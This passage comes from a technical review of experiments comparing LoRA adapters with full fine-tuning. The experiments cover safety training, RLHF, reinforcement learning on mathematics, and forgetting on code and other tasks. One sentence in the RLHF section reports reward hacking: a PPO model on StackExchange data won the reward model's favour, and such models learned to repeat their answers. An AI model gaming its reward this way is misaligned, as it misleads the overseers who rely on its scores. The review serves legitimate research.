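| Learning rate, full | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
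| Learning rate, LoRA | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| LoRA rank | 8 by default, 16 for the 14B model | Not stated |
| Scaling factor α | 16 | Not stated |
| Epochs | 3 for SFT and 1 for DPO, stated for full fine-tuning only | 3 for SFT and 1 for DPO |
| Batch size | Not stated | 128 |
| Stages | SFT or DPO | SFT, DPO, or SFT then DPO |
| General tests | MT-Bench, MMLU, MATH-500, HumanEval | SimpleQA, GPQA, MMLU, IFEval, HHH, AdvGLUE |
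| Safety after SFT | LoRA less safe than full on Qwen, almost equal on Llama | LoRA safer than full on Qwen, almost equal on Llama |

HHH tests whether a model prefers helpful, honest and harmless answers, and AdvGLUE tests language understanding on deliberately altered text. MMLU is the only general test both research groups used, and they may have scored it differently.

The code that Sun, Zhang and colleagues released with their paper, *OGPSA*, doesn't fill the gaps, because it gives training commands only for their own method, which updates every weight. On the eight graphics processors they used, those commands would train on 128 examples at a time in SFT but 256 in DPO, although the paper gives a batch size of 128 for both. Both groups built on the same training software, LLaMA-Factory, so their adapters may have had the same rank if Sun and colleagues left its default settings unchanged.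 Without a stated rank and scaling factor, nobody can exactly reproduce the LoRA runs by Sun and colleagues.

Rank is unlikely to explain the conflict anyway, since Mou and colleagues found that it made only a slight difference. Very low ranks did somewhat more harm to general ability, which is the opposite of what Xue and Mirzasoleiman's linear model predicts. Very high ranks weakened the safety training, possibly because Mou and colleagues kept α at 16 at every rank. The same flaw may affect Xue and Mirzasoleiman's rank experiment.

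### Which differences could explain the conflict

The learning rate is the strongest candidate for explaining the disagreement. Sun and colleagues trained their adapters at ten times Mou and colleagues' rate, and at a hundred times the rate they used for full fine-tuning. Their code uses AdamW, an optimiser that typically changes each trained weight by about the learning rate at every step, so an adapter's weights could grow up to ten times as fast at the higher rate.

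LoRA adapters usually need a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Mou and colleagues observed that too high a rate causes catastrophic forgetting in full fine-tuning, while too low a rate makes LoRA learn slowly. Their choice of 10⁻⁵ for LoRA fits those observations, but they did not publish scores at other rates. Sun and colleagues took 10⁻⁴ from what they call the official implementation and did not report a search either.

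The two comparisons of reasoning models also fit this explanation. In both, LoRA preserved ability better than full fine-tuning, at a learning rate that was no higher. LoRA also preserved ability better in Mou and colleagues' study, where its learning rate was ten times that of full fine-tuning, but it usually didn't in Sun and colleagues' study, where its rate was a hundred times as high. Four studies that differ in many other ways can't establish a rule, but their results are what one would expect if LoRA's apparent retention depended on how gently researchers trained the adapter.

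A controlled experiment on a related task shows that the learning rate can change the outcome of such a comparison. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning for training an encoder, a model that classifies text, to recognise unsafe prompts. Each method had 15 runs with different random seeds. The first test did not establish whether the methods were equivalent to within 2 percentage points. The researchers then selected a learning rate for each method on separate validation data and repeated the test. LoRA's accuracy rose by 1.88 points to 84.45%, full fine-tuning's fell by 0.56 points to 84.07%, and the two were now equivalent to within 1 point.

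The better learning rate also reduced the standard deviation between LoRA runs from 1.99 points to 0.65. If chat models vary as much as the encoder did with the first learning rate, a difference of 2 or 3 points between two single runs means little. But the experiment measured how well each method learned a new task, not what it forgot, and the change in score was far smaller than the 26-point gap on Llama's IFEval score after SFT and DPO.

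Mou and colleagues measured larger weight changes under LoRA than under full fine-tuning in most layers, so their adapters did not preserve ability simply by changing the weights less. This complicates the explanation, but a higher learning rate could still have harmed Sun and colleagues' models by changing the weights even more or in more damaging directions.

The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement about SFT. Nearly all of LoRA's disadvantage in Sun and colleagues' SFT experiments came from IFEval, which Mou and colleagues did not use. MT-Bench includes instructions, but a judge scores each answer as a whole and may miss a broken rule about length or format that IFEval would catch. Mou and colleagues' LoRA models could therefore have lost the same ability without it showing in the results. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's one negative result, on a small chat model, also concerned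 instruction following.

Full fine-tuning did much more damage in Mou and colleagues' experiments than in Sun and colleagues', and differences between tests can't explain why. After SFT at the same learning rate for the same number of epochs, Llama scored 9.34 on MMLU in Mou and colleagues' study and 70.00 in Sun and colleagues'. The most likely causes are the jailbreak data and the strict marking of answers. Batch size could also matter, because smaller batches mean more training steps, and more steps at the same learning rate usually change a model's weights more. Sun and colleagues' 10,000 examples make about 234 steps over three epochs at a batch size of 128. Mou and colleagues' smaller dataset would take about 95 steps at that batch size, but about 760 at a batch size of 16.

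The second stage of training, DPO, helps to explain LoRA's worst results. The reference model π₀ in the DPO loss is normally the model at the start of DPO, so every log-ratio starts at zero and the loss for each pair starts at log 2, even if the SFT model already refuses every harmful request. DPO therefore pushes the model to prefer refusals more strongly than it already does. Full fine-tuning had this problem too, since Llama lost another 14 points on IFEval in the second stage, but LoRA's much higher learning rate could have made the effect worse.

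The length of training may also explain why LoRA did so much better with DPO alone on Llama. One epoch is only about 78 steps at a batch size of 128, and an adapter that starts from zero may not have had time to grow large enough to do much harm. In the two-stage runs, the model had already had three epochs of SFT before DPO. This explanation fits Qwen less well, because after DPO alone its LoRA model was slightly safer than the fully fine-tuned one.

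Both groups had an interest in how well LoRA performed. Mou and colleagues proposed it as a safety patch and studied its rank in detail, while Sun and colleagues used it only as a baseline for their own method. Researchers often tune the method they favour more carefully than its rivals, even without intending to. This could have weakened the results for full fine-tuning in the first study and for LoRA in the second.

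### An experiment to settle the disagreement

Two checks that need little compute could come first. One is to run IFEval on the LoRA models that Mou and colleagues have already trained. If those models lost 10 points or more, as Sun and colleagues' did after SFT, the two groups' SFT results for LoRA would largely agree, and Mou and colleagues would have missed the loss because of the tests they chose. The other is to repeat Sun and colleagues' LoRA runs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, with a stated rank and scaling factor. If IFEval scores recovered substantially at the same StrongREJECT score, that would show that the original learning rate was too high.

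The full experiment would train the same Llama and Qwen models on both safety datasets, with both methods, over a range of learning rates. With four rates for each method and three random seeds, this would require 48 SFT runs per model. Evaluators would save several checkpoints from every run and plot safety against ability, to compare LoRA and full fine-tuning at equal safety and at each method's best learning rate. A smaller set of runs could add DPO as a second stage.

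The results would distinguish between the explanations. If LoRA's curve were above full fine-tuning's on both datasets, LoRA would have a real advantage that Sun and colleagues' settings had hidden. If the curves matched once both methods had well-chosen learning rates, the disagreement would mainly reflect tuning. If LoRA did better on the jailbreak data but worse on PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety examples would matter more than the choice of method.

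The tests would need to include IFEval, MATH-500, and harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Neither group reported a refusal rate on such requests, and Sun and colleagues used only the unsafe half of XSTest. For MMLU, evaluators could check the probabilities the model gives to the four options as well as its written answers. If the fully fine-tuned Llama model still ranked the right option first about as often as before, its score of 9.34 would reflect a failure to answer, and the model would have kept its knowledge without any frozen weights.

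## Experiments on training for helpfulness and human preferences

Training a model to give answers that people prefer changes more of its behaviour than training it to refuse, so a small adapter might lack the capacity to learn the task. Most studies report a win rate, the percentage of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed baseline's. A high win rate shows that the model learned the preferences, but not that it can still do mathematics or recall facts, which few of the studies tested.

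### PPO with adapters in 2023 and 2024

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, used AlpacaFarm, a public kit of data, trained models and simulated judges for RLHF research. They ran PPO on AlpacaFarm's SFT version of LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, with rank-8 adapters on the attention matrices. Full fine-tuning needed eight GPUs and they had two, so they compared their results with the fully fine-tuned PPO model published with AlpacaFarm.

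In the table, the win rate is against OpenAI's text-davinci-003, as judged by a pool of language models. Factual precision is the percentage of correct claims in the model's short biographies of 183 people.

| Model | Win rate | Factual precision | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 37.0 | 39.7 | 19.3 |
| Full PPO, published model | 46.7 | 34.5 | 37.1 |
| LoRA PPO, same KL penalty | 47.5 | 39.4 | 26.7 |
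| LoRA PPO, Jensen-Shannon penalty | 49.8 | 38.2 | 30.7 |
| LoRA PPO, no penalty | 48.2 | 38.4 | 33.9 |

LoRA's lead of 0.8 points over full PPO is too small to matter, and LoRA trained for 100 steps while the published PPO model trained for the equivalent of 40. The scaling factor α had a much larger effect. With α at the software's default of 1 instead of 64, LoRA's win rate was about 6 points lower, which would have put it behind full PPO. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites this experiment as a sign that LoRA can match or slightly outperform full fine-tuning in RLHF, though the narrower finding is that a well-tuned adapter matched one published model.

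Removing the KL penalty did not lower the win rate. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer suggest that LoRA makes the penalty unnecessary because most of the weights stay fixed. But the model's outputs still drifted from the starting model's, and by step 180 the KL divergence was about six times as large without a penalty as with the standard one. Across all their runs, though, the win rate tended to fall once the divergence passed about 0.12 per word fragment. They could not run PPO with full fine-tuning and no penalty, so this experiment does not show whether full fine-tuning would have drifted further. The best win rate came from a different penalty, based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the trained model and the starting model with the average of the two.

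The factual results favour LoRA more clearly. Full PPO lowered precision by 5.2 points, while LoRA with the same penalty lowered it by 0.3. Length explains some of the gap, because the fully fine-tuned model made more claims per biography and a longer biography has to include more obscure facts. Length probably doesn't explain all of it, because LoRA without a penalty made almost as many claims as full PPO and was still 3.9 points more precise, with a slightly higher win rate. This hints that LoRA retains abilities better at equal alignment, but the evidence comes from one fully fine-tuned model and one kind of question, with no reported margin of error.

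Sidahmed and colleagues at Google trained both versions themselves. The table gives their results for PaLM 2 S, the largest text model they trained. A larger PaLM 2 model judged the answers. The first row is the percentage of harmless answers, the last is the percentage of correct actions in operating a phone, and the others are win rates against an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 S.

| Task | Before RL | Full | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 1 |
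|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 75.5 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 98.2 |
| Helpfulness | 50 | 63.0 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 87 | 86.5 | 85 |
| Summaries of chats | 50 | 73.2 | 75.5 | 73.1 |
| Operating a phone | 77.7 | 81.6 | 86.4 | 77.7 |

At rank 16, LoRA learned about as much as full fine-tuning. Rank 1 was enough for harmlessness but achieved only about 60% of the gain in helpfulness and none of the gain in operating a phone. This fits the idea that refusal needs few directions and helpfulness needs more. The evidence is noisy, though, since rank 4 beat rank 8 on helpfulness. Sidahmed and colleagues also contradict themselves, writing in the text that policies improve with rank but in a caption that rank made no significant difference.

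LoRA did less well on the smallest model. Its win rate on Reddit summaries was 31.7%, compared with 48.4% for full fine-tuning, a gap the paper describes as marginal.

*Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) studies ways to run PPO in less memory. PPO needs the starting model to calculate the KL penalty. With LoRA, switching the adapter off recovers that model, so a second copy doesn't need to be stored. The same method works for the reward model, and the two changes together saved about 20% of the memory.

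Santacroce and colleagues also concluded that LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning at the SFT stage. Their supporting table compares LoRA SFT with a model that had full SFT followed by LoRA PPO, so it doesn't test the two SFT methods directly. Elsewhere they compare full SFT with the same PPO model, which allows an indirect test. Each cell below gives the percentage of wins for the SFT model, then for the PPO model, with GPT-4 as the judge and ties left out.

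| Data, Llama 7B | Full SFT against PPO | LoRA SFT against PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, with answers ranked by GPT-4 | 43.6 – 43.4 | 35.2 – 53.0 |
| Assistant conversations | 41.7 – 42.2 | 47.7 – 42.1 |
| Summaries | 31.6 – 44.8 | 28.2 – 50.7 |
| StackExchange questions | 46.4 – 42.0 | 45.9 – 43.1 |

LoRA SFT did worse than full SFT on the instructions and the summaries, better on the conversations and about the same on StackExchange. These mixed results are only weak evidence that LoRA SFT is worse in general. The adapters had rank 128, so limited capacity is unlikely to explain the two poor results.

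The StackExchange row also shows that freezing weights doesn't prevent reward hacking. The reward model scored the PPO model's answers higher than those of the SFT model it started from on 89.8% of prompts, but GPT-4 slightly preferred the SFT model's answers. PPO models trained on this data often learned to repeat their answers.

### *LoRA Without Regret*

These early studies tested LoRA with only one or a few settings and often did not run full fine-tuning themselves. In 2025, *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, made a better controlled comparison by varying the rank from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate separately in each condition, including full fine-tuning.

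The SFT experiments used one dataset for instruction following and another for reasoning. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning reduced the loss at almost the same pace. Low-rank adapters matched that pace at first and then slowed, sooner at lower ranks. LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning when the batch size was large, and a higher rank did not help. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the MLPs, even with the same number of parameters. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer had adapted only attention, as had Sidahmed and colleagues, so their results may understate what LoRA can learn.

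The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and perhaps fifteen times in runs of under 100 steps. By that standard, Mou and colleagues used about the right ratio between the two rates in safety training, while Sun, Zhang and colleagues used one that was far too high if their rate for full fine-tuning was well chosen.

In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems and Qwen3-8B on a larger, harder set, rewarding correct answers. On the harder set, LoRA at every rank and full fine-tuning had almost identical learning curves and scores on held-out AIME problems. LoRA also worked well over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning did.

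Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in its finding that LoRA can match full fine-tuning, which it repeats in its *LoRA Primer*, part of the documentation for its training service. *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, a small outside replication by mlsquare, also found that LoRA can match full fine-tuning in SFT and reinforcement learning when data are scarce.

### Why reinforcement learning may need little capacity

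Thinking Machines had expected the rank-1 result from an argument about information. In the kind of reinforcement learning it used, called policy gradient, the model writes an answer y to a prompt x and training then applies

update = advantage × ∇ log π(y | x)

The gradient on the right is the change to the weights that would make this answer more probable. The advantage is a single number that measures how much better the reward was than average. Anyone with the model and the answer can calculate the gradient without knowing the reward. Everything the update reveals about which answers earn rewards must therefore come through the advantage, and if the advantage can take B different values,

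information per answer ≤ log₂ B bits

Marking an answer right or wrong supplies about one bit of information, however long the answer is. The Llama experiment used 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so training supplied at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on all of that model's matrices has about 3 million parameters. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter can store nearly 20 times as much information as training supplies.

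SFT supplies far more information, because the model learns from every word of the example. At roughly one bit per word fragment, 50,000 answers of 300 fragments each contain up to 15 million bits, more than a rank-1 adapter can hold. Memorising the examples exactly would require storing all of this information, but learning the general pattern requires less.

The same reasoning applies to RLHF. A reward model gives a graded score, but a score with 256 distinct levels carries only 8 bits per answer. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer's main run used 256 answers at each of 100 steps, which is about 205,000 bits at that rate, to train 16.7 million parameters. The reasoning applies less well to DPO. The label on each pair is one bit, but the two answers often come from other models or people, so the model can also learn from the text itself, as it does in SFT.

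Even with enough capacity, a rank-1 adapter may not learn a task, because the change the task needs may not fit into one direction per matrix. This could be why rank 1 failed to improve Google's phone-operating model. The argument also doesn't directly address forgetting, since an update that carries only one bit of information about the reward can still change the weights a lot if the learning rate is high. Full fine-tuning receives the same few bits, so the argument gives no reason to expect it to forget more.

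Yin, Wu and colleagues dispute the rank-1 result in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025). They trained reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics with more than a dozen methods and found that rank-1 adapters severely limited what the models learned. In their main comparison, the average score was 40.5 for the starting model, 44.9 after full fine-tuning, 42.5 with rank-32 LoRA, and 46.6 with DoRA, a LoRA variant that trains the size and direction of the weights separately.

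The printed averages don't equal the means of the six test scores beside them. The recalculated means are 36.6 for the starting model, 38.8 for full fine-tuning, 36.6 for LoRA and 40.6 for DoRA. DoRA still has the highest average, but LoRA no longer shows a gain over the starting model.

The learning rate may explain why. Every method in this comparison used the same rate, 10⁻⁵, whereas Thinking Machines found that LoRA needs about ten times the rate of full fine-tuning. Yin and colleagues say that further experiments with other rates and ranks support their conclusions, but the low LoRA score in the main comparison could still mean that the adapter had barely trained. The result in *SRPO* (2026), which introduces a new reinforcement learning method, falls between the two. Rank-128 LoRA reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on AIME 2024, a gap of less than one problem out of 30.

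### Which studies measured retention

Santacroce and colleagues, Thinking Machines, and Yin and colleagues tested their models only on the kind of task they had trained them on, as did Sidahmed and colleagues in their main results. These results show how well the models learned that task, but not whether they kept their other abilities. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer measured one other ability, factual precision. Lin and colleagues measured several when they compared LoRA with model averaging, and found that LoRA reduced the loss of general abilities but also lowered the reward.

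*A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) reports the broadest measurements, from more than 300 experiments with LoRA and QLoRA. None used full fine-tuning, so the results show how much models forget when trained with adapters, but not whether they forget less than with full fine-tuning. The table gives scores before and after training on preferences for helpful answers. BBH is a set of 23 difficult and varied tasks.

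| Model | Test | Before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | MMLU | 53.5 | 51.9 | 53.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | BBH | 38.5 | 37.1 | 38.2 |
| Mistral-7B, pre-trained | MMLU | 59.0 | 58.9 | 59.4 |
| Mistral-7B, pre-trained | BBH | 39.5 | 41.7 | 41.8 |

The losses are small, and DPO caused almost none. On the instruct model, DPO also taught the preference better, with a win rate of 15.3% against GPT-4, compared with 8.1% after SFT. Since both methods froze the same weights, the difference must come from the objective or the settings, such as the learning rate, which was four times higher for SFT.

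Alignment training can fail even when a model's benchmark scores hold steady, so measuring only retention can miss the failure. After DPO, the pre-trained model's MMLU and BBH scores rose slightly, but its score on a toxicity test, where higher is better, fell from 1.26 to −9.38.

Zhu and colleagues' experiment on Qwen2.5-7B is one of the few comparisons of frozen and full training for helpfulness DPO that also tested something else. The fully fine-tuned model was better at follow-up questions.

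*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a self-published book, reports the most dramatic result in favour of freezing, but also the least reliable. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with full fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on AIME fell from 45.8% to 22.2% when it reasoned at length before answering. With LoRA, accuracy was 46.7%. The gap is too large to be chance, since Verma averaged three or four runs of the test for each model. But full fine-tuning lasted 200 steps and LoRA training only 100, and the LoRA model's frozen weights were stored in 4 bits. The comparison also doesn't show how much each model learned from the training problems, so LoRA may have preserved the ability by changing the model less.

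Thinking Machines saw no such collapse. With a well-chosen learning rate, full fine-tuning did as well as LoRA on AIME, and Yin and colleagues' fully fine-tuned model also improved on AIME. So the damage in Verma's run probably came from its particular settings. Policy-gradient training tends to cause less forgetting, whether or not the weights are frozen, because it uses the model's own answers.

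## Experiments outside alignment: do adapters forget less, or only learn less?

An adapter may preserve old abilities because it learns as much as full fine-tuning while disturbing less of the model, or because it learns less. Telling these apart requires a clear measure of learning, which programming and mathematics provide. For example, a program either passes its tests or fails them. Much of the evidence that adapters forget less comes from experiments on these subjects rather than on alignment.

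### LoRA on code and mathematics

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) ran the comparison that later papers on forgetting usually cite, in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B, a pre-trained model from Meta, on four kinds of data. Two consisted of questions with answers, about 110,000 on programming and 395,000 on mathematics. The other two continued pre-training on raw text, up to 20 billion word fragments of Python code or mathematical web pages. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256 on each kind of data.

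Biderman and colleagues searched for a good learning rate for each method, and on the question-and-answer data LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. They also raised the scaling factor α in step with the rank r, so the multiplier α/r stayed at 2, whereas the rank experiments in safety training had kept α at 16. Biderman and colleagues found that high-rank adapters learned much less when α was too low, and that raising the learning rate to compensate made training unstable.

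They measured learning by the share of HumanEval programs or GSM8K problems that the model got right. They measured retention by its average accuracy on HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to. They scored all three using the probabilities the model assigned to fixed answer options, so refusals and formatting errors could not lower the scores. Random guessing would average about 33%.

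After 16 epochs on the programming questions, retention was 50.9% with rank-64 LoRA and 41.4% with full fine-tuning. The LoRA models had scored about 65% after one epoch, so full fine-tuning had probably removed most of the model's advantage over guessing. After 16 epochs on the mathematics questions, the methods were almost equal, at 56.7% for rank-256 LoRA and 55.9% for full fine-tuning.

These figures compare models after the same amount of training, when the low-rank adapters had learned less. After four epochs on the programming questions, LoRA solved 35.8% of HumanEval problems at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256. Only rank 256 matched the best result from full fine-tuning, 49.7% after eight epochs.

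The table pairs rank-256 LoRA models with fully fine-tuned models that scored similarly on the target task, which was HumanEval for code and GSM8K for mathematics.

| Training data | LoRA training | LoRA target score | LoRA retention | Full training | Full target score | Full retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming questions | 4 epochs | 49.8 | 63.1 | 8 epochs | 49.7 | 44.6 |
| Mathematics questions | 2 epochs | 60.7 | 60.7 | 1 epoch | 60.4 | 59.8 |
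| Raw code | 20 billion fragments | 22.4 | 61.7 | 4 billion fragments | 21.8 | 59.9 |
| Raw mathematics | 16 billion fragments | 20.3 | 62.0 | 4 billion fragments | 22.4 | 62.9 |

On the programming questions, LoRA's retention score was 18.5 points higher than full fine-tuning's at the same HumanEval score. Stopping full fine-tuning earlier would not have closed the gap, since its retention score had already fallen to 59.5% after one epoch. However, the two models may not have been equally good at programming. In a second test, which sampled more varied solutions from models trained for four epochs, full fine-tuning did better than rank-256 LoRA when each model had fewer than 64 attempts. But that fully fine-tuned model's retention score was 51.2%, 11.9 points below LoRA's.

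LoRA has little or no advantage in the other three rows. On the mathematics questions, it retained 0.9 points more than full fine-tuning at a GSM8K score of about 60%, but full fine-tuning retained more at higher scores. Full fine-tuning reached 64.1% on GSM8K with a retention score of 59.9%, while the LoRA model with the same retention reached 62.5%. Biderman and colleagues concluded that full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off in mathematics. With gaps this small and only one model per condition, a tie is just as plausible.

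When trained on raw code, LoRA retained slightly more of the model's earlier abilities than full fine-tuning did, but it needed five times as much text to learn the same amount. On raw mathematics, LoRA learned less without retaining more. Its GSM8K score never rose above 20.3%, while full fine-tuning reached 29.3% and still had a retention score of 61.8%.

LoRA therefore had a large advantage only where full fine-tuning did great damage. Biderman and colleagues suggest that mathematics is closer than code to what the model had already learned, since mathematical problems and mathematical web pages consist largely of English sentences. The successful adapter was also fairly large. At rank 256, the adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has one eighth as many trainable numbers as the matrix. Smaller adapters forgot less but never learned enough programming to be compared with full fine-tuning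 at equal skill.

Two common ways of restraining training did not reproduce LoRA's result on the programming questions. Full fine-tuning forgot about as much with weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off parts of the attention layers during training) as without them. LoRA's solutions to the HumanEval problems were more varied than full fine-tuning's, but less varied than the original model's. Any difference in the text counted as a new solution, so some of that variety may be only in formatting.

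### When an adapter has little to forget

A study of BERT shows how badly a comparison can mislead when the methods learn different amounts. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) trained BERT on four GLUE tasks in turn: judging whether a conclusion follows from a passage, whether two sentences mean the same thing, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether a film review is positive. Pandey ran this sequence five times with full fine-tuning and five times with rank-8 LoRA.

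By the end of training, accuracy on the three earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 19.9 points under full fine-tuning and 0.6 points under LoRA. But final accuracy across the four tasks was higher under full fine-tuning, at 64.5% compared with 59.5% under LoRA.

Both results can be true because Pandey measured forgetting from the accuracy that the model reached just after training on each task. A model that never learns a task has nothing to forget. The final scores make it possible to work out how much each method had learned. Three of the four tasks had time to suffer forgetting, so

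average accuracy just after training = final average accuracy + ¾ × average forgetting

This gives about 79.4% for full fine-tuning and 60.0% for LoRA. Full fine-tuning had learned far more than LoRA, so it still finished 5 points ahead after losing about 15 points.

LoRA may have learned almost nothing. On the public validation sets for these tasks, always choosing the more common answer would be right about 60% of the time on average. The likely cause is the learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which was used for both methods and was probably too low for LoRA. A repeat on RoBERTa, a similar model, has the same weakness. LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning (1.7 points against 24.2), but its final accuracy was also lower (59.3% against 64.8%).

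Pandey argues that freezing, not low rank, prevents forgetting. In runs that froze different shares of the model, forgetting dropped sharply once more than about 95% of the parameters were frozen. Training only the final classifier, with no low-rank update, came close to LoRA's result. These results fit Pandey's explanation, but they would also occur if the mostly frozen models had barely learned the tasks.

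A third method in the study, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. At its best setting, the model forgot 15.5 points and had a final average accuracy of 67.0%, the highest of the three methods. LoRA forgot the least but had the lowest average accuracy, so ranking the methods by forgetting alone would put the least accurate one first.

### How much LoRA still forgets

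LoRA also loses abilities that a better training method could save. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K with rank-16 adapters and measured retention on the same three tests as Biderman and colleagues. They then added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = new-task loss + λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Here θᵢ is one of the adapter's weights, θᵢ⁰ is its value at the start of training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ estimates how much that weight matters to the old abilities. Before training, the researchers run a batch of examples of each old task through the model and calculate the slope of its loss with respect to each adapter weight. Fᵢ is the square of that slope. The method, LaLoRA, is named after the Laplace approximation, which treats the loss around the starting point as a bowl that is steeper in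 some directions than in others, so training can move freely where the bowl is shallow.

The table shows two settings for LaLoRA, one chosen to favour retention and one to favour learning. It also includes a uniform penalty, which treats every adapter weight as equally important.

| Training | Retention | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| LaLoRA, favouring retention | 64.9 | 24.0 |
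| LaLoRA, favouring learning | 63.5 | 25.3 |
| Uniform penalty, favouring retention | 65.7 | 18.4 |
| Uniform penalty, favouring learning | 63.3 | 24.8 |

LaLoRA recovered 4.0 points of retention and lost 0.8 points on GSM8K, a loss smaller than the variation between its three runs. The original weights were frozen in every row, so plain LoRA lost those 4 points unnecessarily. The uniform penalty recovered 2.4 points without lowering the GSM8K score. Keeping the adapter's changes small, without knowing which weights mattered, was therefore enough to achieve more than half of the recovery.

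Sliwa and colleagues estimated importance from the same three datasets that they used to measure retention, which could make the method look better than it is. But the penalty still reduced forgetting on all three tests when they estimated importance from WinoGrande or ARC-Challenge alone. It also improved the trade-off across a wide range of ranks, so choosing a better rank doesn't seem to replace it. Estimates that accounted for interactions between weights did no better than the simple one. The experiments had no full fine-tuning baseline, so they show how much forgetting LoRA could avoid, but not how its forgetting compares with that of full fine-tuning.

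### Which type of adapter forgets least

LoRA is only one way to leave the original weights fixed. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PEFT-Arena*, compared many adapters with full fine-tuning and found the best results with orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT). LoRA adds a matrix to the frozen weights, whereas OFT multiplies them by one:

W′ = WR

R is an orthogonal matrix, so it rotates its input without changing lengths or angles. OFT builds R from small blocks along its diagonal to save parameters. Larger blocks allow more complicated rotations.

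The researchers trained the pre-trained model Qwen2.5-7B and the chat model Llama3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics and, separately, on medicine. They measured general ability as the average score on IFEval, BBH and Natural Questions (a test of factual knowledge). The table gives the changes, in percentage points, after SFT on 50,000 mathematics examples. KeepLoRA is a variant designed to prevent forgetting. PiSSA moves the strongest components of each original matrix into the adapter and trains them, much as Apple did in its server model.

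| Method | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, general | Llama, mathematics | Llama, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +15.33 | −12.74 | +6.27 | −13.20 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | +7.17 | −7.75 | −3.56 | −16.46 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +10.07 | −8.76 | −1.73 | −15.83 |
| OFT, block size 32 | +11.63 | −2.60 | +2.97 | −12.30 |
| OFT, block size 64 | +10.93 | −11.00 | +1.67 | −13.28 |
| KeepLoRA, rank 8 | +5.23 | −3.22 | −12.43 | −12.29 |
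| PiSSA, rank 8 | +9.23 | −22.19 | −26.96 | −43.28 |

On Qwen, rank-8 LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning but learned less than half as much. If full fine-tuning lost general ability in proportion to what it learned, it would have lost 6.0 points at LoRA's level of learning, whereas LoRA lost 7.75. On Llama, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on both measures, since its mathematics score fell and it lost more general ability. These results are among the clearest counterexamples to the claim that LoRA forgets less.

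OFT with a block size of 32 did far better on Qwen, losing 2.6 points where the straight line gives 9.7. But doubling the block size removed the advantage, and in medicine the version with blocks of 32 lost 4.6 points, slightly more than the line's 3.9. Such an inconsistent advantage could partly be chance. Some of the researchers had also helped develop OFT, so an independent test would carry more weight.

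The general scores may reflect more than lost ability. Training on worked solutions to hard problems may have taught the models to write long answers, and some of these may not have fit within the evaluation's context length of 1,024 tokens.

*PEFT-Arena* also reports that much of the loss can be undone after training by reducing the strength of the finished OFT adapter, which means shrinking its rotation. At a scaling of 0.4, Qwen's gain in mathematics rose from 11.63 to 12.80 points, and its general loss of 2.60 points became a gain of 0.56. The trained adapter had moved the model further than the new skill required. Reducing the strength of other adapters and of full fine-tuning also recovered general ability, but stopping training early did not give the same results.

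Changing the objective had an even larger effect than changing the adapter. When the researchers used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems instead of SFT, Qwen's general score rose with every method, by 1.71 points with full fine-tuning, 1.30 with LoRA and 1.93 with OFT. The mathematics gains were also close, between 11.6 and 12.6 points. Freezing the weights made little difference because there was no general loss to prevent.

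### Separate learning rates and repeated runs

The ranking of adapters changed when researchers tuned each one separately. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, point out that *PEFT-Arena* used one learning rate for all its SFT runs and trained each configuration once. They compared LoRA, OFT, PiSSA, DoRA, MiLoRA (which starts from the weakest components of each matrix) and HRA (which builds its rotation from reflections). They chose a learning rate for each adapter on separate development data and trained each one with three random seeds.

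They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 examples each of mathematics and programming, and measured forgetting as the drop in the probability the model gave to ordinary Wikipedia text. LoRA forgot least on average in four of the six mathematics settings (three adapter sizes for each model) and in both programming settings. They also taught an image generator to draw a particular cat, and LoRA changed its other pictures least at three of four adapter sizes. Overall, LoRA had the least effect on what the model could already do in nine of the twelve settings.

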